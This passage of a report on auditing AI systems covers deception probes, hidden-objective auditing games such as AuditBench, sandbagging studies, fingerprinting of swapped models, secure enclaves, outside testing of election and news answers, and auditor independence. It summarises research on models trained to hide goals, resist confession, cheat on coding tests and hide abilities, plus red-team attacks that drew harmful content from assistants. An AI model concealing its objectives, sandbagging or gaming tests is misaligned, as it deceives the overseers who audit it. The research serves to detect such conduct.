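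The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie. Without access to any hidden layers, it reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though results for one model, Mistral, kept improving with deeper access.

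With the most data and full access, however, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Extra training data tended to make the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor looking for deception in a real product will not know in advance what form it takes, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant number.

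The study has other limits. Two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. A trained probe is also an odd stand-in for an auditor. It learns from thousands of labelled examples, which a real auditor seldom has, but it cannot follow up a strange answer, read a memo or question an engineer. Other methods might achieve more with the same resources. The exact exchange rates are therefore unlikely to apply to a commercial assistant.

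The broader pattern is more credible because it has a clear explanation in each task. A company has a weak case for refusing a fairness audit to protect the model's internals, since the auditor mainly needs many outputs. An auditor who suspects the company of tampering with the answers needs either access to the internals or a way to ask questions anonymously.

### Finding a goal that a model hides

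In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train such systems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed had only API access, which let it send messages and read replies, whereas access to the model's weights and training data allowed teams to find the objective.

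This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The game also does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) helps a little with both problems, because AI agents can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. Single agents found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so 42% of the time. Success depended on tools for interpreting the model's activations and a search tool for its training data, so deeper access to the model was only part of the advantage. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

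AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations, and trained each into a model in four different ways. All 56 resulting models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator then examined them with various tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

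With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of them used the model's internals. In each, a second AI system wrote many varied prompts, and the model with the hidden behaviour had to continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message or begin its reply with chosen words. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator inferred the hidden behaviour from that.

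White-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The investigator often followed false leads or failed to understand good ones. For example, a tool correctly flagged that a model was registering the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was cheating on coding tests. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

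AuditBench weakens the assumption that deeper access always leads to a better audit, but it does not show that access to internals is useless. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one or a human expert might interpret the same signals better. AuditBench also implanted the behaviours through narrow training, which may make them easier to find than flaws that develop by accident. The best-performing tools need more than a consumer chat window, which does not normally let users write part of the assistant's reply, so "black-box access" might or might not be enough to use them.

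*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities. It found that outputs alone were unreliable, that examining the models' internals helped but caused false alarms, and that being allowed to train the models helped most. Together, these games support the claim that outputs can be insufficient. They also suggest that an auditor negotiating with a company should value training data, fine-tuning and flexible control over prompts at least as highly as a complete view of the activations.

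### Is the tested system the one people use?

Users gain little from an audit of a system they never use. A company might update the model after the audit, replace it with a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or deliberately give the auditor a safer version.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied a related problem, in which services that sell access to other developers' models substitute or alter those models. This appears to be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. Asking a model what it is does not help much. It may correctly report its family name but not its size or whether someone has compressed it, and a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's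 writing from that of its compressed version, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Word probabilities are stronger evidence, but several large providers, including Anthropic, did not supply them when the researchers checked in March 2025.

*One Token Is Enough* describes a simpler fingerprint. When asked for random numbers, language models give some more often than others, and the most common ones differ from model to model. Suppose an auditor asks the tested model for a random number 200 times and gets 37 in 60 of the replies. After the release, the auditor asks the public product 200 times and gets 37 in only 24. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference, so something has changed.

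An auditor who detects a change in a service still has to find out what changed. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many fingerprinting methods compare a service with one reference set-up, so an honest company that changes its standing instructions or randomness settings can look as if it has replaced the model. For a safety audit, a change of instructions may matter as much as a new model. The auditor therefore needs the company's record of changes as well as the fingerprint.

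A dishonest company can also defeat a careless check by recognising known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by using the cheaper model for a random share of requests, as Cai and colleagues describe. Auditors can make this harder with new questions that look like ordinary use, sent from accounts that the company cannot link to them. When the weights are secret, the auditor must also record the fingerprint during the audit, because there is no public copy to compare with later. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do this from their second assurance level upwards. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a variant in which a trusted auditor holds secret verification material and checks the summaries of a model's reasoning that users can see.

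Special hardware could provide firmer proof. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer and the auditor load the model and the tests into a protected part of a computer. The hardware runs the tests and signs a record of the results, which goes into a public register. Users can then check that they are dealing with the audited model. The researchers built a prototype with Llama-3.1. A company with a commercial assistant would also have to run its public service on suitable hardware, and the signed record would need to cover the filters and instructions around the model.

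### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and several providers restricted a feature of their services after researchers showed how much of a model it could help reconstruct. An auditor given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it or have it stolen. Someone who audits several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

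Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that learns the test questions can train its next model on them and make the results meaningless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a workable arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets.

The most established way to give auditors access to confidential material is to have them work at the company's offices or on its monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements, and take away only what both sides have agreed. Inspectors of nuclear facilities work on site, and companies considering a merger examine each other's records in closed "clean rooms". AI companies have also used on-site review. For example, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the hacking incident. This arrangement suits documents and interviews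 particularly well, but the company controls the building, the computers and often the timetable.

Remote access can be nearly as deep as having the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor could run white-box methods on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights. The auditor might develop a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. OpenAI offered a limited form of remote access when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its servers. A more flexible interface is harder to secure, because an auditor could combine several harmless-looking results to reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

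A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out, which protects both sides. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* an early trial it ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this 2024 trial involved only GPT-2 and a public dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to lose.

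In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. Its partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the audit organisation AVERI, ran confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model. This is a significant advance, although Flash Lite is one of the smaller Gemini models and a benchmark needs only the model's outputs. Studying activations inside an enclave, or following up a surprising answer there, would be more demanding. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and plans to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

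Cryptographic proofs are further from routine use. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else about the model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists such proofs among the techniques that OpenMined's software draws on, but the trials with Anthropic and Google used enclaves. Cai and colleagues note that proofs require a lot of extra computation for large models.

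None of these methods can show that the company has handed over everything relevant. To find that out, the auditor has to compare records of computing use, sample logs at random and talk to staff who feel free to speak.

Logs are also difficult to share because they contain users' private conversations. EU law already gives approved researchers a route to some of the data held by large platforms, but a person's messages to a chatbot may be more sensitive than anything on a public feed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive to share and summarize it for the auditor. The auditor would then have to check that system, perhaps by planting conversations with known problems and seeing whether the summary mentions those problems.

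A company may still refuse to share evidence. If it has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, which they say established auditing standards already provide for. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

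## Testing assistants and platforms from outside

When a company refuses access, or nobody has asked for it, researchers and journalists can still study its product from outside. They can send scripted questions, simulate users, compare responses to matched requests, scrape public pages or collect data that users donate.

### Scripted questions

The simplest outside test is a fixed list of questions. The tester decides in advance what counts as a wrong answer, sends each question several times in new conversations, and stores every reply with its date and settings. People or another AI system then grade the replies, which gives a failure rate for those questions.

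A stored archive can also help answer questions that nobody had when testing began. When the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October 2026 to fabricating its survey data, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit, had been putting common voter questions to seven AI services since July. IFPG (2026) reports in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* that 869 of its 151,872 stored answers quoted a Wedgewood poll, and that these answers appeared on 83 of the 85 days of testing. Because 797 of them cited at least one of eight websites that collect polls, the testers could also trace how the false numbers had reached the AI services. The testers could not tell how many voters had read the false numbers.

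A script also fixes the wording, whereas real users misspell, ramble and ask follow-up questions. Companies often object on these grounds. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes one complaint that the testers' queries were "rare" and unlike normal use, and a similar complaint from the search company DuckDuckGo. IFPG tried to avoid the problem by copying popular searches word for word from Google's autocomplete. This is better than inventing questions, although people may not talk to a chatbot the way they type into a search box.

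### Simulated users and matched pairs

A simulated user, or "sock puppet", is an account a tester sets up to look like a particular kind of person. The tester chooses an age, a place and some interests, gives the account a history by watching videos or chatting, and records what the product then offers. On a video platform, this can show whether the recommendations lead a 13-year-old from ordinary dieting clips to extreme ones.

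In hundreds of tests, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers to ask AI assistants about school attacks, assassinations and bombings. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) reports that eight of ten services gave detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails even when the user seems to be a child. It doesn't measure how often real teenagers ask such things, and a new account lacks the months of conversation that a real teenager's account may contain. The company may also recognise automated accounts and treat them differently.

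In a paired test, the auditor sends two versions of a request that differ in one attribute, as the housing and hiring studies did. Suppose an auditor asks 500 voting questions in both English and Spanish. In 460 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so these pairs don't show which language gets worse answers. In 30 of the other 40, only the Spanish answer is wrong, and in 10, only the English one is. If language made no difference, each of those 40 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen only about once in 500 audits. The auditor can fairly conclude that Spanish speakers get worse answers to these questions.

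A paired test identifies a difference more easily than its cause. In IFPG's data, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The models may be weaker in Spanish, or they may have found less material in Spanish, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in that language. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of 2,400 answers from six models, also compares the two languages.

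Testers can easily change more than one attribute by accident. NPR asked five assistants for voting advice as a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations. Four eventually gave both the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates, but none gave the independent a list. The three personas differed in their politics and in the issues they cared about, and one lived elsewhere, so the test cannot show which difference mattered.

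### Scraping and donated data

Scraping means using a program to copy large numbers of web pages. An auditor can scrape a marketplace every hour to see whether it ranks its own products first, or collect a social network's public posts to check how quickly it removes illegal ones. The method covers far more material than a person could read, and it records what the platform actually published. But it misses personalised feeds, private groups and anything that appears and disappears between visits. It is of little use for auditing assistants, because their conversations are private except for the few that users publish.

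Users can donate their own data, either through a browser extension that records what they see or by downloading their history and sharing it. For its 2021 RegretsReporter study, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, recruited more than 37,000 volunteers who could flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of the flagged videos. WildChat collected a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share what they typed.

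Donated data is the only one of these methods that captures real use, and it can supply realistic questions for scripted tests. But donors are self-selected. Someone who talks to an assistant about suicide every night may be especially unlikely to donate those chats, so a low rate of such conversations in donated data is weak evidence that they are rare. Chats can also contain private facts about friends and relatives who never agreed to share them.

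### News answers in 14 languages

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a large scripted test of AI assistants. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they selected 30 core questions that audiences had asked and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions the source had not expressed.

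Of the answers tested, 45% had at least one significant issue. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that got the news wrong. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, and included answers that gave no source or cited one that did not support the claim. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 30% to 37%. Answering a French question about Elon Musk, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as news.

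The choice of questions strongly affects the total. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more sports questions would have given every assistant a better score.

The testers told the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which few users do and which may have created extra chances to misquote it. The graders were judging how AI companies treated their own employers' journalism while those employers were asking for more control over its use, which may have affected their judgments. They knew the material well, but the figures would have been more convincing if independent graders had marked a sample of the same answers.

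The study followed an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, in which 51% of answers had a significant issue. The comparable BBC figure in the second round was 37%. Because results improved in a short time and developers have released many new models since, the 45% should not be read as a current rate. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

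### Voting rules before the US midterms

The archive that revealed the fake polls came from a much larger project. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the tests across 63 close races for Congress and state governorships. NPR reported the results the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

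In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers found that 5.9% of answers had errors that could do practical harm, such as making someone miss a deadline or vote on the wrong day. This second figure is probably more useful to a regulator. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

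A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The average therefore depends on how many answers the testers collected from each service. It is not the error rate a typical voter would encounter, since far more people use some services than others. The announcement also omits the number of October answers graded, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The questions about attacks on candidates covered only attacks on Democrats, which would be a serious flaw in a test of political bias but matters little for questions about registration deadlines.

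The States United Democracy Center (2026), a US non-profit, looked at nearly 1,000 AI answers to election questions from the preceding autumn and winter. The assistants directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A voter who followed such a link could have caught many of the errors that IFPG found.

### The app and the developer interface

Anthropic objected to the result for Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, a spokesperson said that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. An API connects other companies' software to a model and can omit the instructions and filters that the consumer app adds. Anthropic had recently changed the app's instructions to improve its replies to people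 who ask for voting advice, and a test through the API could miss such a change.

IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them comparable. This was the right check, but it was internal, and its value depends on how many answers IFPG compared. Suppose Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the API and 20% of the time in the app. Comparing 50 answers from each would miss the difference about two times in three, while comparing 200 from each would usually detect it. Anthropic's objection is also incomplete, because a safeguard that "may" have been inactive might have made no difference to a question about deadlines.

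Other evidence shows that the interface can matter a great deal, though not always in the direction companies suggest. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to draw harmful content out of four assistants through 420 multi-turn conversations. The attacks worked 62% of the time on ChatGPT's API and 38% of the time in its app. On Gemini, they worked slightly more often in the app (67%) than on the API (62%). They worked only 5% of the time on Meta AI, which had no public API, because a filter stopped most requests before the model could reply.

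Even the ChatGPT result is hard to interpret. The researchers had tested one model through the API, while the app mostly used a smaller one and sometimes a stronger one. The gap between the API and the app may be due to the app's filters or to the different models, and an outsider cannot tell which. It makes no difference to users which one prevented the harm.

Auditors keep using APIs because they are cheaper and easier to automate, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). An API also lets them choose a model and start each conversation afresh. The results matter to the many businesses that build products on the API. But they may not hold for the app, as the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) indicates. A sensible design would run most questions through the API, repeat a random sample by hand in the app, and publish both rates.

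Outsiders also don't know how often people ask the question, because only the company has that data. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in its app were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These figures come from the company's own analysis of 250,000 conversations. They support the complaint that NPR's requests for voting advice were unusual, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a week would still receive 10,000 such requests. Estimating the harm requires data from both sides, since it means multiplying the company's figure by the testers' failure rate.

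### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor runs 300 of the self-harm conversations from the earlier example and the assistant handles all of them correctly. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

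> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An assistant that fails in 1% of conversations would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in twenty. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 trials without a failure. A press release announcing "no failures in 50 tests" is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

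The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated sampling often breaks this assumption. Imagine that the 300 trials were really 30 scenarios, each run ten times. If an assistant that handles a scenario once nearly always handles it again, the auditor has learned about 30 scenarios and not 300, and the bound rises to about 10%. In most cases the truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians estimate an effective number of trials:

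> effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of repeats per scenario and r measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten repeats and an r of 0.2, the 300 trials give about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.8%. The EBU study also has many answers per question, since its 2,709 answers are based on 30 core questions. An auditor who wants an overall failure rate should therefore usually spend money on more scenarios before more repeats. Repeats are useful when even a rare bad answer to a particular question would be dangerous.

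Because assistants personalise their answers, the bound applies only to the kind of user the auditor simulated. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the things that can change a chatbot's answer. If an assistant never failed with new accounts but failed 10% of the time with lonely users who had talked to it for months, 300 clean trials on new accounts would not reveal those failures. An auditor who wants a 1% bound for each of ten groups needs 300 clean trials in every group, or 3,000 in all.

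Memory makes an assistant even harder to test, because each trial can influence the next if the assistant remembers it. Auditors normally switch memory off or open a fresh account each time. This keeps the trials independent, but it also removes the feature that may cause the harm. To test the effect of memory, the auditor has to treat a whole account history as one trial, which could mean building 300 accounts with weeks of conversation in each. Few outside groups could afford this, so histories donated by users may be a better source.

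The upper bound on the failure rate also assumes that the grader notices every failure and that the product stays the same throughout the test, and auditors should check both. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the product changes during a two-month test, the result may average a good version with a bad one.

### Terms of service, lawsuits and safe harbours

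Outside testers can work without the company's help, but not if the company stops them. The terms of consumer apps commonly forbid automated access and attempts to get round safeguards, which is roughly what a thorough audit involves. This pushes careful researchers from the app to the API, where the results are less informative about what ordinary users experience.

Companies have used account bans and lawsuits against people who research their platforms. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political adverts they saw. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech, alleging among other things that the group had scraped the site in breach of its terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.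 Even a successful defence is expensive, so smaller organisations may choose not to publish.

Researchers in the United States now face less risk of prosecution for audits. Christian Sandvig, who studies how to audit algorithms, joined a lawsuit over the federal anti-hacking law. In 2020 a court held that researchers do not commit a crime under that law by opening fake accounts against a website's terms. The Supreme Court read the same law narrowly the following year. Companies can still sue for breach of contract, as LinkedIn successfully did against hiQ, a firm that scraped its public profiles.

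*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their products in good faith and report problems responsibly. The legal promise is not to sue them for this work, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for it. The technical promise is at least as important in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court. It is also harder to keep, since someone seeking instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies would not choose who evaluates them.

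Adoption has been partial. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. The AI developer Cohere allowed adversarial testing of its API. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that its customers can adopt. Such texts deal mainly with lawsuits, so a researcher who relies on one should check whether it also protects their account. Lawmakers have done less. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the real obstacle was companies' control of their own services.

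A safe harbour would not make testers fully independent either. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who controlled the computers, funding and model access that twelve African evaluation projects relied on. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. A developer that gives researchers free API credits can withdraw them, and the researchers know this when they decide what to test.

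### Data that EU law opens to researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to share data with researchers. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits, can ask for public data, such as posts and view counts. "Vetted" researchers can also request internal data, which might include how a recommendation system ranked posts or how many users saw a false claim before the platform removed it.

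To be vetted, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, disclose the project's funding, show that the data is necessary for studying risks to society in the EU, and protect it properly. The researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there. If the regulator approves the request, it sends the platform a formal demand. The platform can ask for changes because it does not have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

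The public-data route has had a poor start. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. That December it fined X, partly for breaching the duty to give researchers access to such data. The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, so researchers have had little more than a year to use it. An application, a possible dispute over trade secrets and the analysis can easily take longer than that.

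Article 40 covers the same very large services as the yearly audits, including ChatGPT. Many useful questions about an assistant can be answered with totals alone, so researchers would not have to see anyone's conversations. A vetted researcher could request the number of people in a member state who asked the assistant about voting in the week before an election, then apply an error rate from scripted tests to that number. A journalist would generally need to find a university partner before requesting the same data.

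## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An audited company usually chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. Under a White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from strict entry requirements. But the accord does leave these questions open, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

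### How an honest auditor bends

Suppose a firm charges $500,000 to audit an assistant against the self-harm criterion from the earlier example, and the assistant's developer provides 40% of the firm's income. The developer asks the firm to stop each test conversation at fifty messages, because longer ones are rare and expensive to run. The firm agrees, and so misses most of the failures. In the third week it finds some odd replies, but the contract doesn't cover the month needed to investigate them. The firm writes in its draft report that the assistant "often missed suicidal thoughts expressed in slang". The developer's lawyers suggest "opportunities for improvement with informal language", which is also true. The audit's scope, effort and wording have all shifted in the developer's favour without anyone lying.

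A company can also get a biased result by choosing among auditors who all report their findings honestly. Suppose an AI assistant's true failure rate is exactly at the threshold, so that an honest test is equally likely to pass or fail it. If the company asks three firms for a trial run and hires one that reports a pass, it will find such a firm 1 − (½)³, or seven-eighths, of the time. Choosing or replacing an auditor to get a more favourable opinion is called auditor shopping. It gives even firms that no client has rejected a reason to be lenient, since a reputation for leniency helps them win the next contract.

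A contract can make the auditor's fee independent of the result. Brundage and colleagues support such a rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the company.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms, both audited and advised Enron, a Texas energy company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half for consulting. Andersen helped design arrangements that Enron used to hide almost $1 billion of investment losses, then audited the accounts that contained those arrangements. In early 2001 it removed a senior partner from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. Enron went bankrupt that December. According to the Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the firm gave up its US licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over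 its handling of the audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then other firms had bought most of the business.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, though the company still pays the auditor. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

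The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its best-known figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. This does not mean the accounts were wrong. For the four largest firms, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). In the 2025 inspections it was 8% (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB selects audits mainly by risk, so these figures do not show the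 rate for all audits, and they could change if the selection did.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests a less comfortable explanation, that the PCAOB's board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, may have removed findings that the inspectors proposed. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and a fall as large as the actual one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The article describes its explanation as speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

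Enforcement has also dropped. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left that summer, and five afterwards. Inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). An outsider can't tell from the published rates alone whether the largest firms' audits improved or the inspections became less strict.

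### The experiment in Gujarat

Reformers can seldom measure the effect of a change in the audit market, because a new law usually applies to everyone at once. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured it with a randomised experiment, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting factories there to have a yearly environmental audit. The system was strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

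The factories, however, chose and paid the auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

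- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

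The other plants stayed under the old system. Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors in advance how likely a back-check was.

The back-checks showed that auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as compliant. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the legal limit and 7% were above it, while the colleges found 19% just under it and 59% above it.

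Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the colleges found only 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. Earlier work by Max Bazerman and others had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. In Gujarat, however, a change in incentives was enough to make the same people much more accurate.

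About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

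The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the pollution limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

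### What carries over to AI

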